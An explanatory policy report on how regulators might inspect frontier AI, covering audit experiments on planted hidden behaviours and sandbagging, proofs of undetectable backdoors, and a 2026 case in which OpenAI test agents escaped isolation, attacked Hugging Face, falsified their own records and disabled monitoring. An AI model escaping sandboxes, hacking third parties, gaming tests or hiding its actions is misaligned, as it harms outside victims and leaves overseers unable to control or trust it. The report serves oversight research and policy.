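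An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58%.

Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

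Part of the problem was how the agent used the evidence. In one case, an internal tool picked out features related to competitive programming, which was directly relevant to the hidden behaviour, but the agent then asked general questions about coding. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger agent or an experienced person might have used the same clue better.

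The result also supports public access less strongly than it seems to. The most successful tools either fed the model raw text outside its usual chat format or wrote the beginning of its answer for it. Commercial interfaces often do not allow this, so an inspector would need the developer's cooperation to use such tools, even though they do not require access to the model's internals.

The agent also lacked the training data, which the successful teams in Marks and colleagues' game had. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that training data can reveal what queries miss. They trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. None of the five kinds of query-based test revealed the loyalty unless the auditors already knew which politician the model favoured,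 and even then the best test succeeded in only 17% of attempts.

Another AI model could pick out the planted examples when it read samples of the training data, but it became less precise as their share fell. The lowest share tested was about 3%, which is plausible for the relatively small datasets developers use in fine-tuning. But 3% is more than 100,000 times the share of 250 harmful documents in a billion, so the method might find nothing in pre-training data.

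### A limit that full access cannot remove

Some planted behaviours could escape even an inspector with full access. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model passes the bank's accuracy tests, but the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

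The researchers proved that if the bank can only query the model, a dishonest firm can plant such a backdoor in any model so that no efficient method will find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. A method is efficient if the computation it needs does not grow disproportionately with the size of the problem. The rule of three does not help here, because no feasible number of random queries would include a trigger.

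The other result applies when the bank has the complete model and its training data. Let D be any efficient test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. For certain types of model, the researchers showed that

|P(D = 1 for a backdoored model) − P(D = 1 for a clean model)|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the problem's size. The test raises the alarm about equally often in both cases, so an alarm tells the bank nothing.

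Both proofs rest on assumptions from cryptography that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but the security of online banking depends on similar ones. If an inspector had a method that reliably detected these backdoors, she could also use it to solve problems that mathematicians have been stuck on for years.

The proof for full access covers two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, but not the transformers behind today's chatbots. It shows that no efficient inspection of weights and data can be certain to find every backdoor in every kind of model. It does not suggest that backdoors are common or that all of them are undetectable.

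*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the threat is narrower when an attacker plants a backdoor only through labelled examples in the training data. The model learns from those examples a rule for when to misbehave. An inspector who knows the training procedure and has as many examples as the attacker used can run the same process to get her own copy of the rule. The copy's error rate will be no higher than the larger of the backdoored model's two error rates, one on inputs that should trigger the misbehaviour and the other on inputs that should not. An attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too complicated for anyone to learn efficiently.

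Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. But the inspector needs examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour, which the weights do not supply. In practice, these come from testers' attacks or incident records. Kaneko's result is also about reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists.

In the full-access proof by Goldwasser and colleagues, the dishonest firm followed the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampered only with the procedure's random numbers. An authority could therefore get more protection from supervising the training than from inspecting the result. It might supply the random numbers itself, or demand proof that the developer generated them properly. This works best when the authority can specify the whole training procedure, which governments cannot do for frontier models.

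### Would these results hold for a frontier model?

Most of the models in these experiments were small or a few years behind the leading systems, and researchers had built the hidden behaviours into them. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours implanted through this kind of narrow training may leave clearer traces than those that develop gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses a similar method to evaluate internal tools, also says it is unclear whether gains on implanted behaviours carry over to natural ones. The internal tools may therefore perform better in these tests than they would on real problems.

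Internal access could instead be worth more than the experiments suggest, because a frontier model has more complex behaviour and asking varied questions may cover less of it. Settling this would require comparing different kinds of access on the same frontier model.

Some of these studies now use frontier models as auditors. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) uses GPT-6 Astra to look for planted flaws in small medical models by querying them. The auditor also receives the weights of two models, neither of which has a flaw. The comparison can therefore show whether access to weights causes or prevents false alarms, but not whether it helps an auditor find a real problem.

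The inspectors in these games also had good reason to expect something hidden. All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, as did two of the five in the sandbagging contest. Suppose that only one real model in 100 has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and that a test catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of harmless models. Out of 10,000 models, the test would flag 90 dangerous ones and 990 harmless ones, so only one flagged model in 12 would be dangerous. Most of the experiments measured how often inspectors found hidden behaviours, and only the sandbagging contest made a serious effort to measure how often they wrongly flagged a model.

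### Matching the access to the question

| What the inspector wants to know | What helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | More queries and better analysis of the answers | The queries must resemble real cases |
| How often does a known failure occur? | More queries, taken from real use | Rare failures need very large numbers |
| Did the developer report the model's real responses? | Internal activity, including layers near the input | Tested only on very small models |
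| Is this reply a lie? | One layer of internal activity, plus labelled examples | Poor results on new kinds of lie |
| What could the model do without its safeguards? | Retraining | May overstate what users can do today |
| Is the model underperforming on purpose? | Retraining | False alarms |
| Has someone planted a hidden behaviour? | Training data and varied queries | No method can find every case |

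An authority investigating discrimination in a recruitment tool would do better to ask to submit 10,000 test applications than to ask for the weights. If an authority doubts a developer's claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model, it should ask to retrain the model, even if that means accepting fewer queries. Retraining has the strongest experimental support of any form of deeper access, although Article 2 of the EU's implementing regulation does not mention it.

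## What goes wrong when the overseer depends on the developer?

The inspectors in those experiments could examine a model, but most authorities work mainly from what a developer tells them. The developer knows more than they do and largely chooses what to report and when. If a report describes no serious problems with the model, the authority cannot easily tell whether the model is safe or the report is incomplete.

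### Reading a clean report

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that hiding bad news can be self-defeating. If buyers know that a seller has information about a product, and can check whatever he discloses, they will assume the worst about anything he leaves out, so he does better to disclose almost everything. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails when buyers are unsure whether the seller has the information, because they can't tell a seller who is hiding bad news from one who knows nothing.

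Like Dye's buyers, authorities that oversee AI usually can't tell why a developer has reported no incidents. The developer may have had none, failed to notice one, or withheld one.

Some invented figures show how little a clean report can prove. Suppose one developer in five has a serious incident in a given year, developers notice 60% of these incidents, and they report 70% of those they notice. They then report 42% of all incidents and leave out 58%. Among developers that report nothing, the share that had an incident is

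(0.2 × 0.58) ÷ (0.2 × 0.58 + 0.8) ≈ 13%

A clean report therefore lowers the authority's estimate only from 20% to 13%. If a law made developers report every incident they noticed, a clean report would still leave the estimate at 9%, because developers would miss 40% of incidents. If they noticed every incident but still reported only 70%, a clean report would leave it at 7%.

### How OpenAI learned of its own agents' attack

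In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can break into software through a particular flaw. OpenAI ran the models as agents in sandboxes and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The benchmark's makers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended. Agents given such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

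*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, mostly to learn how ExploitGym would score them. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

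That report also supplies most of the dates on which somebody noticed something.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and going online without permission |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator control of Artifactory | Responders followed up an alert, found the message board and advised that the test could continue |
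| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity made Artifactory fail | Responders found the takeover and took Artifactory offline; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents got online again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Responders followed up an alert and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files |
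| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

Hugging Face knew it had an intruder, and OpenAI had the alerts and logs. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. If an authority had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI could honestly have replied that it knew of no such attack.

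Some warning signs never reached the right people. OpenAI's responders had found the message board by 27 June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not see its significance. An inspector who interviewed those leaders would have learned less than one who read the responders' notes. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

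None of the agents alerted a human either. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

### Three researchers at OpenAI's offices

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI added seven bullet points to what it had announced on 21 July when Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack about a week later. OpenAI's full report and the outside investigation both appeared on 26 August, so for five weeks outsiders had to rely largely on partial accounts from the two companies.

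Goyal and colleagues use the investigation as an example of how little authority outside auditors have. They note that it involved three researchers, six days and seven agreed questions, that the researchers could not query the main model, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' own report confirms each of these points, though it puts some of them in a better light:

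- **Researchers:** Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another research organisation. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.
- **Time:** OpenAI had planned two days and then invited them back twice, for two days each time.
- **Questions:** Six of the seven resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.
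- **Main model:** OpenAI told them that it had also locked the model away from its own researchers after the incident.
- **Redaction:** OpenAI could not remove the scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

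The agreed scope left out the questions a regulator would probably care about most, such as whether the incident was part of a pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

OpenAI's choice of evidence also affected what the investigators could find. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators picked messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Most of the relevant agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

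For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts selected by a simple search. These covered slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own records, in at least 96 transcripts. They would have missed this if they had published after the first visit. They do not accuse OpenAI of trying to mislead them, and OpenAI provided the larger set after they showed that the smaller one was incomplete.

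Their independence was also limited. Because nobody could read so much text in six days, they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They also acknowledge that METR needs good working relationships with developers. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and say this influenced some of their drafting decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

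### Why California's law did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

The definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A catastrophic risk counts once it has materialised, and *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face compromised servers and exposed private data, but there are no reports of physical injury.

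The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This provision comes closest to fitting the incident, because agents did falsify records. But it excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception, and it covers only behaviour that materially increases catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could argue that ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, but would still have to prove the increase in risk. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the incident did not trigger the reporting duty.

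A broader definition would hardly have changed when officials heard of the attack, because OpenAI announced it one day after making the connection. It could have mattered more for the earlier break-ins, but if the law had covered the takeover that OpenAI found on 5 July, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the day the attack began. Only a report soon after the alert of 27 June would have given officials time to intervene, and OpenAI's responders had judged that alert too minor to stop the test.

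### The Medicare incident

OpenAI agents also gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September.

A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second delay, because such deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident. The first would have been shorter only if OpenAI had monitored its agents better or someone else had spotted the intrusion. Australian officials could not have learned of this particular access by testing OpenAI's models. They would have needed OpenAI's logs or signs of the access in their own network records.

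### California's case against OpenAI

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry and asks anyone with information about similar incidents to come forward. An OpenAI spokesman said the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

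On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. Bonta's office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without* (2026). The claims rest on general California law against public nuisances and unfair competition, and no court has tested them yet.

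The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, so it is hard to tell how serious they were. Some may have been as serious as the July attack, and others may have harmed nobody.

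California built much of its case against OpenAI from the company's own publications and other reports. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts", and redacted messages. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling and of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. It argues that the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them.

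OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He cited its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards, and said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* offers some support for this last point, reporting that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies.

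The lawsuit may also make companies less willing to volunteer information. The complaint cites OpenAI's own report from early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A developer whose report is used against it in court has a reason to publish less next time, unless the law requires the report.

Other state officials seem to have struggled with basic facts. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. According to OpenAI, the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that only a few of its staff used.

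### Volkswagen: a car that recognised the test

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. A Volkswagen Jetta that met the American limits in the laboratory emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Its software used signals such as steering, speed and engine running time to recognise official tests, and turned up the emission controls only during those tests.

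Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator retested the cars and still found excessive emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

The comparison with AI holds for evaluation awareness, since repeating the official test gives the same false reassurance each time.

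Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that cheated emissions tests, so someone in the company knew the truth and investigators could find the person responsible. A language model, however, can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone planning or noticing it. Regulators could also buy the same cars as customers, drive them and compare their exhaust with a legal limit in grams. They cannot buy a developer's internal model, and nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring how likely an agent is to exceed its authority.

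### Cruise: a video without an explanation

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a self-driving taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department says it saw video only up to the first stop and learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. A law firm investigating for Cruise found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that connection problems had sometimes interrupted it and staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The department received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. A year later, Cruise admitted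 to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to influence an investigation.

Cruise, like OpenAI in July, held the best record of what its system had done, and officials at first saw only the part the company showed them. Another source then revealed what was missing, as Hugging Face's announcement did for OpenAI.

The Californian officials were otherwise much better placed than those who oversee frontier models. The crash happened on a public street, with an injured victim, witnesses and an emergency response, so nobody could overlook it. The department could take the taxis off the road by suspending a permit, whereas OpenAI needed no permit for its tests. Cruise's staff also knew about the dragging when they met the regulators, while OpenAI says it found no evidence linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, and no court has found otherwise.

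### What outsiders found without special access

The researchers in West Virginia exposed the fault with a road test that cost less than $100,000 and required no access to Volkswagen's software. Other researchers later analysed about 900 versions of engine software and found signs of test-detecting code in more than 400, so inspecting the code could have worked too.

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru submitted 1,270 photographs of members of parliament to three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. The systems wrongly classified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When researchers tested the systems again the following year, all three companies had greatly reduced the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru had only black-box access, but they chose their photographs carefully and knew the correct answers.

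Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents without access to OpenAI, because the agents left traces on Hugging Face's machines. NPR reports that outside researchers have since found more incidents in which agents used websites in ways OpenAI had not intended.

In each of these cases, the fault either was common enough for a modest test to find or affected something outsiders controlled. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox but stays within its developer's network leaves outsiders no such evidence.

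### Which harms would deeper access have prevented?

Testing before release, the main form of government access in the United States and the United Kingdom, would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. An inspector with that model's weights might have found that it cheats on impossible tasks, but examining one copy at a time would have shown little about what hundreds of copies could do together.

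Continuous access to OpenAI's incident records would have been more useful. From late May, an inspector who read them could have learned that agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. But OpenAI's own responders had much of this information and let the tests continue. To prevent the attack, the inspector would have needed to judge the danger differently and have the power to stop the tests.

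The incidents that California says OpenAI has not explained are a stronger reason for deeper access. If OpenAI has records of more than 80 losses of control, an official who could read them would not have to rely on the company's summary. Similarly, if California's officials had had a right to immediate copies of the crash data, they would have learned within a day or so that Cruise's taxi had dragged the pedestrian.

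Weak duties explain why SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report the attack, and they may explain part of the delay in telling Australia about Medicare. The Volkswagen case also shows how slowly authorities can act on good evidence. Regulators had the road measurements in the spring of 2014 but did not publicly accuse the company of cheating until 16 months later.

Money could be an obstacle even for an authority with full legal access. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models in six days, or 4% of the American testing centre's annual budget. OpenAI provided the computing free and, by the third visit, had raised the speed limit on their analysis tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. An authority with the same transcripts but an ordinary customer account would have needed far longer to search them.

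## How could governments see more without exposing secrets or model weights?

Developers have serious objections to giving governments a right to examine their models and records. Inspectors could leak a model's weights or pass trade secrets to a competitor, and hosting them takes up staff time. American companies could also argue that some inspections are unconstitutional. Technology and careful working arrangements can address many of these objections, but they cannot stop a government from misusing what it learns.

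### Stolen weights and leaked methods

Theft of the weights would be the worst leak. The thief would get the product of a very expensive training run and could easily remove most of the model's refusals. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. Every agency that holds a copy gives thieves another target, and governments have been careless with secrets before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people.

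An inspector seldom needs her own copy of the model weights, because she can work on the developer's machines, which already hold them. The remaining danger is that someone steals her login details. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a design study from the research institute GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore prefer on-site work with company-managed devices for the most sensitive access.

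Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an inspector who learns how a company halved its training costs cannot be made to forget it. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* cites a Reuters report that AI companies worry about evaluators taking such knowledge to rivals.

Other fields protect confidential information by restricting how people can inspect it and where they can work afterwards. In American patent cases, a company's opponents read its source code on a secured computer, cannot take copies and have every visit logged. Senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that inspectors under strict rules of this kind could pose less risk than a developer's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

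### A research interface

Structured access gives an inspector some of the benefits of white-box access without giving her the weights. She writes a short program that specifies which of the model's internal activity to record or change, and sends it to the developer's server. The server checks that the program is allowed, runs it on the model and returns only the results. It also logs what she did.

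*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a public service in the United States that works this way. Researchers anywhere can study the internal activity of large open-weight models on its machines, including a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The National Science Foundation gave the service $9 million, so building such an interface costs little by a frontier developer's standards. The service has no secrets to protect, though, because anyone can download those models.

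The developer of a secret model would have to limit what leaves the server. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fill a terabyte. If the interface returned at most 100 megabytes a day, enough for about 2,000 long transcripts, even an inspector who could disguise the weights as results would need 27 years to extract them. She could still extract smaller secrets, as researchers did when they worked out the width of OpenAI's models from word probabilities.

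Fine-tuning can work through an interface too, and developers have sold it this way for years. An inspector could therefore retrain a model without holding its weights.

The main weakness is that the developer runs the server and can therefore see which questions the inspector asks. In principle, the developer could also return results from a different model.

### A computer that neither side can look into

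A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It could keep a government's test questions secret from the developer and the developer's weights secret from the government:

1. The two sides agree on a program that will run the test, and on what it may output, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly.
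2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the program, as in hardware attestation, so that both sides can check that it is the one they agreed on.
3. The developer encrypts the weights, and the government encrypts its questions, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and erases everything else.

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and AISI. They used GPT-2, a public model from 2019 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, in place of a secret one. Much larger models can also run in protected mode. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that protected mode slowed most queries by less than 7% in tests of models with up to 70 billion parameters on a single chip.

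Protecting a frontier model is more complicated because it needs many chips that constantly exchange data. Charnock and colleagues add that the parties still had to be online at the same time, and that such tools must become less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale.

Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attack. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker must be able to open the machine, so the risk depends on who houses the enclave. A developer might read the questions or forge a signature, and a government might read the weights. Keeping the enclave at a site that both sides watch would reduce this risk.

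Even a perfect enclave works only for questions the inspector can specify in advance. She cannot browse or follow up on a strange answer without first agreeing on a new program.

### Proofs that reveal only their conclusion

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose the developer in the water-company case claims that none of 500 known intrusion manuals is in its training data. It first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the whole dataset. Changing one document would change the code, so the developer cannot swap the dataset later. It then searches the data privately and publishes the result with a proof that it ran the search correctly on the committed data.

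The proof works by turning every step of the search into equations between polynomials. If the developer cheated at any step, at least one pair of polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. The inspector picks a random point from a very large set F and checks whether the two sides agree there. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

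d ÷ |F|

With a degree of one billion and a set of 2^128 values, the chance is about 3 in 10^30. Additional cryptography hides the data during the check.

The method is slow because the proofs take a long time to produce. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) proved that a 13-billion-parameter language model had computed an output correctly. Each proof took up to 15 minutes, so proofs for an evaluation of 10,000 such outputs could take 2,500 hours on the same equipment.

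Proofs about training are further from practical use. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Proving a single training step on 16 images took 15 minutes, although checking the proof took about a tenth of a second. At that rate, proving one pass through 50,000 images would take 33 days, and a frontier model is many thousands of times larger than this classifier.

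Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) built a system for this kind of audit in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, and tested it on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. The system hides the data and weights, but the developer has to reveal the architecture, which leading companies also treat as secret.

Spot checks would take less computation. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training, and an inspector picks some of the intervals between them at random, repeats the training for those intervals and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested related methods on small language models in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. By the rule of three, if a developer had falsified 1% of the intervals, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. The inspector needs the training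 data for the intervals she checks, so she would have to work at the developer's site or in an enclave.

No proof can establish that a dataset contains nothing dangerous, because someone first has to define "dangerous" precisely enough for a computer to check. For example, a proof that the dataset contains none of 500 known manuals would not rule out a manual that nobody has listed.

### Inspectors with a desk at the plant

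Some problems are found only when a person examines a company's systems directly. In March 2026 METR's researcher at Anthropic found that changing one setting made the company's systems mislabel an agent's traffic, which then bypassed monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another bug, which had left some agents' calls unmonitored, within 24 hours of hearing about it.

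Nuclear power has relied on resident inspectors for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each plant. Federal rules require the operator to give them an office and immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, and forbid staff to announce an inspector's arrival. The European Commission has a similar right on paper to the access that an AI developer's employees have, but only during an evaluation.

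Resident inspectors can still miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Inspectors on site had seen some of the symptoms without realising what they meant, much as OpenAI's responders did with the agents' message board.

Bank supervision is a closer comparison, because examiners mostly read records and question staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, permanently stations examiners at those with more than $500 billion in assets. Under American law, a bank can show its supervisor a legally privileged document without losing that privilege.

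A similar rule protecting privileged documents could ease one of AI developers' main worries, that a court could make them hand over assessments of their AI to people suing them. After a breach at the bank Capital One, a court ordered it to give the plaintiffs a security consultant's report. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that AI assessments could create the same risk, and that companies can avoid this risk by refusing assessments while they remain voluntary. The rule would not hide the underlying facts from a court.

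Inspectors may also grow too close to the people they inspect. Rotation and waiting periods help, but each rotation replaces someone who knows the company's systems with someone who has to learn them. Someone also has to act on what inspectors find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved supervisory findings against it, and the Fed's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

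The cost to developers is probably modest. They have to vet inspectors, supply laptops and answer questions, which Charnock, Williams and colleagues compare to taking on new employees. The cost to governments is higher. Placing two inspectors at each of six companies, at $500,000 a year per inspector, would cost $6 million a year, more than half the American testing centre's budget. Banks and nuclear operators pay most of the cost of their own supervision through fees, and AI developers could do the same.

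### What the US Constitution allows

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of a crime by showing that the visit follows a neutral inspection plan.

The US Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Frontier AI is regulated far more lightly and would probably not qualify today. A written demand for records is legally much safer. Courts generally enforce one if it is relevant to a lawful inquiry and reasonably specific, and if the company can challenge it before complying.

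The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms, but added that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. In the *Monsanto* pesticide case, it found that the government could owe compensation for revealing trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. Congress could therefore demand a developer's data and owe less compensation if officials kept it secret.

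One of xAI's arguments against California's data law is that it violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states blocked parts of another California law because they required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech. A company speaks much less when it hands over existing logs or weights than when it writes an opinion about its own risks. Direct inspection may therefore be easier to defend under the First Amendment than the reports that states now require.

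A law could survive all these challenges and still be open to political abuse. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "ideological neutrality". An official with access to training data could cite the same standard to press a company about how its model describes the president. Even without inspection powers, the administration has already stopped its testing centre from publishing and asked companies to withhold models from a foreign institute.

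Parliament or Congress can make abuse harder by limiting inspections to listed dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and by requiring written reasons that a court can review. An independent commission would put some distance between inspectors and the government of the day, but perhaps not much. Members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve fixed terms, yet Trump dismissed one in June 2025. In a country whose institutions cannot restrain its leaders, developers and citizens would have good reason to prefer outside assessors who do not answer to the government.

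### From pledge to pilot

Private assessors are now getting some of the access that governments lack. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such a team permanently. He promised desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of internal risk-assessment staff. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Sam Altman followed the same day and spoke of "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

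METR had already tried a lighter arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' full reasoning. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire, and METR could publish without their approval.

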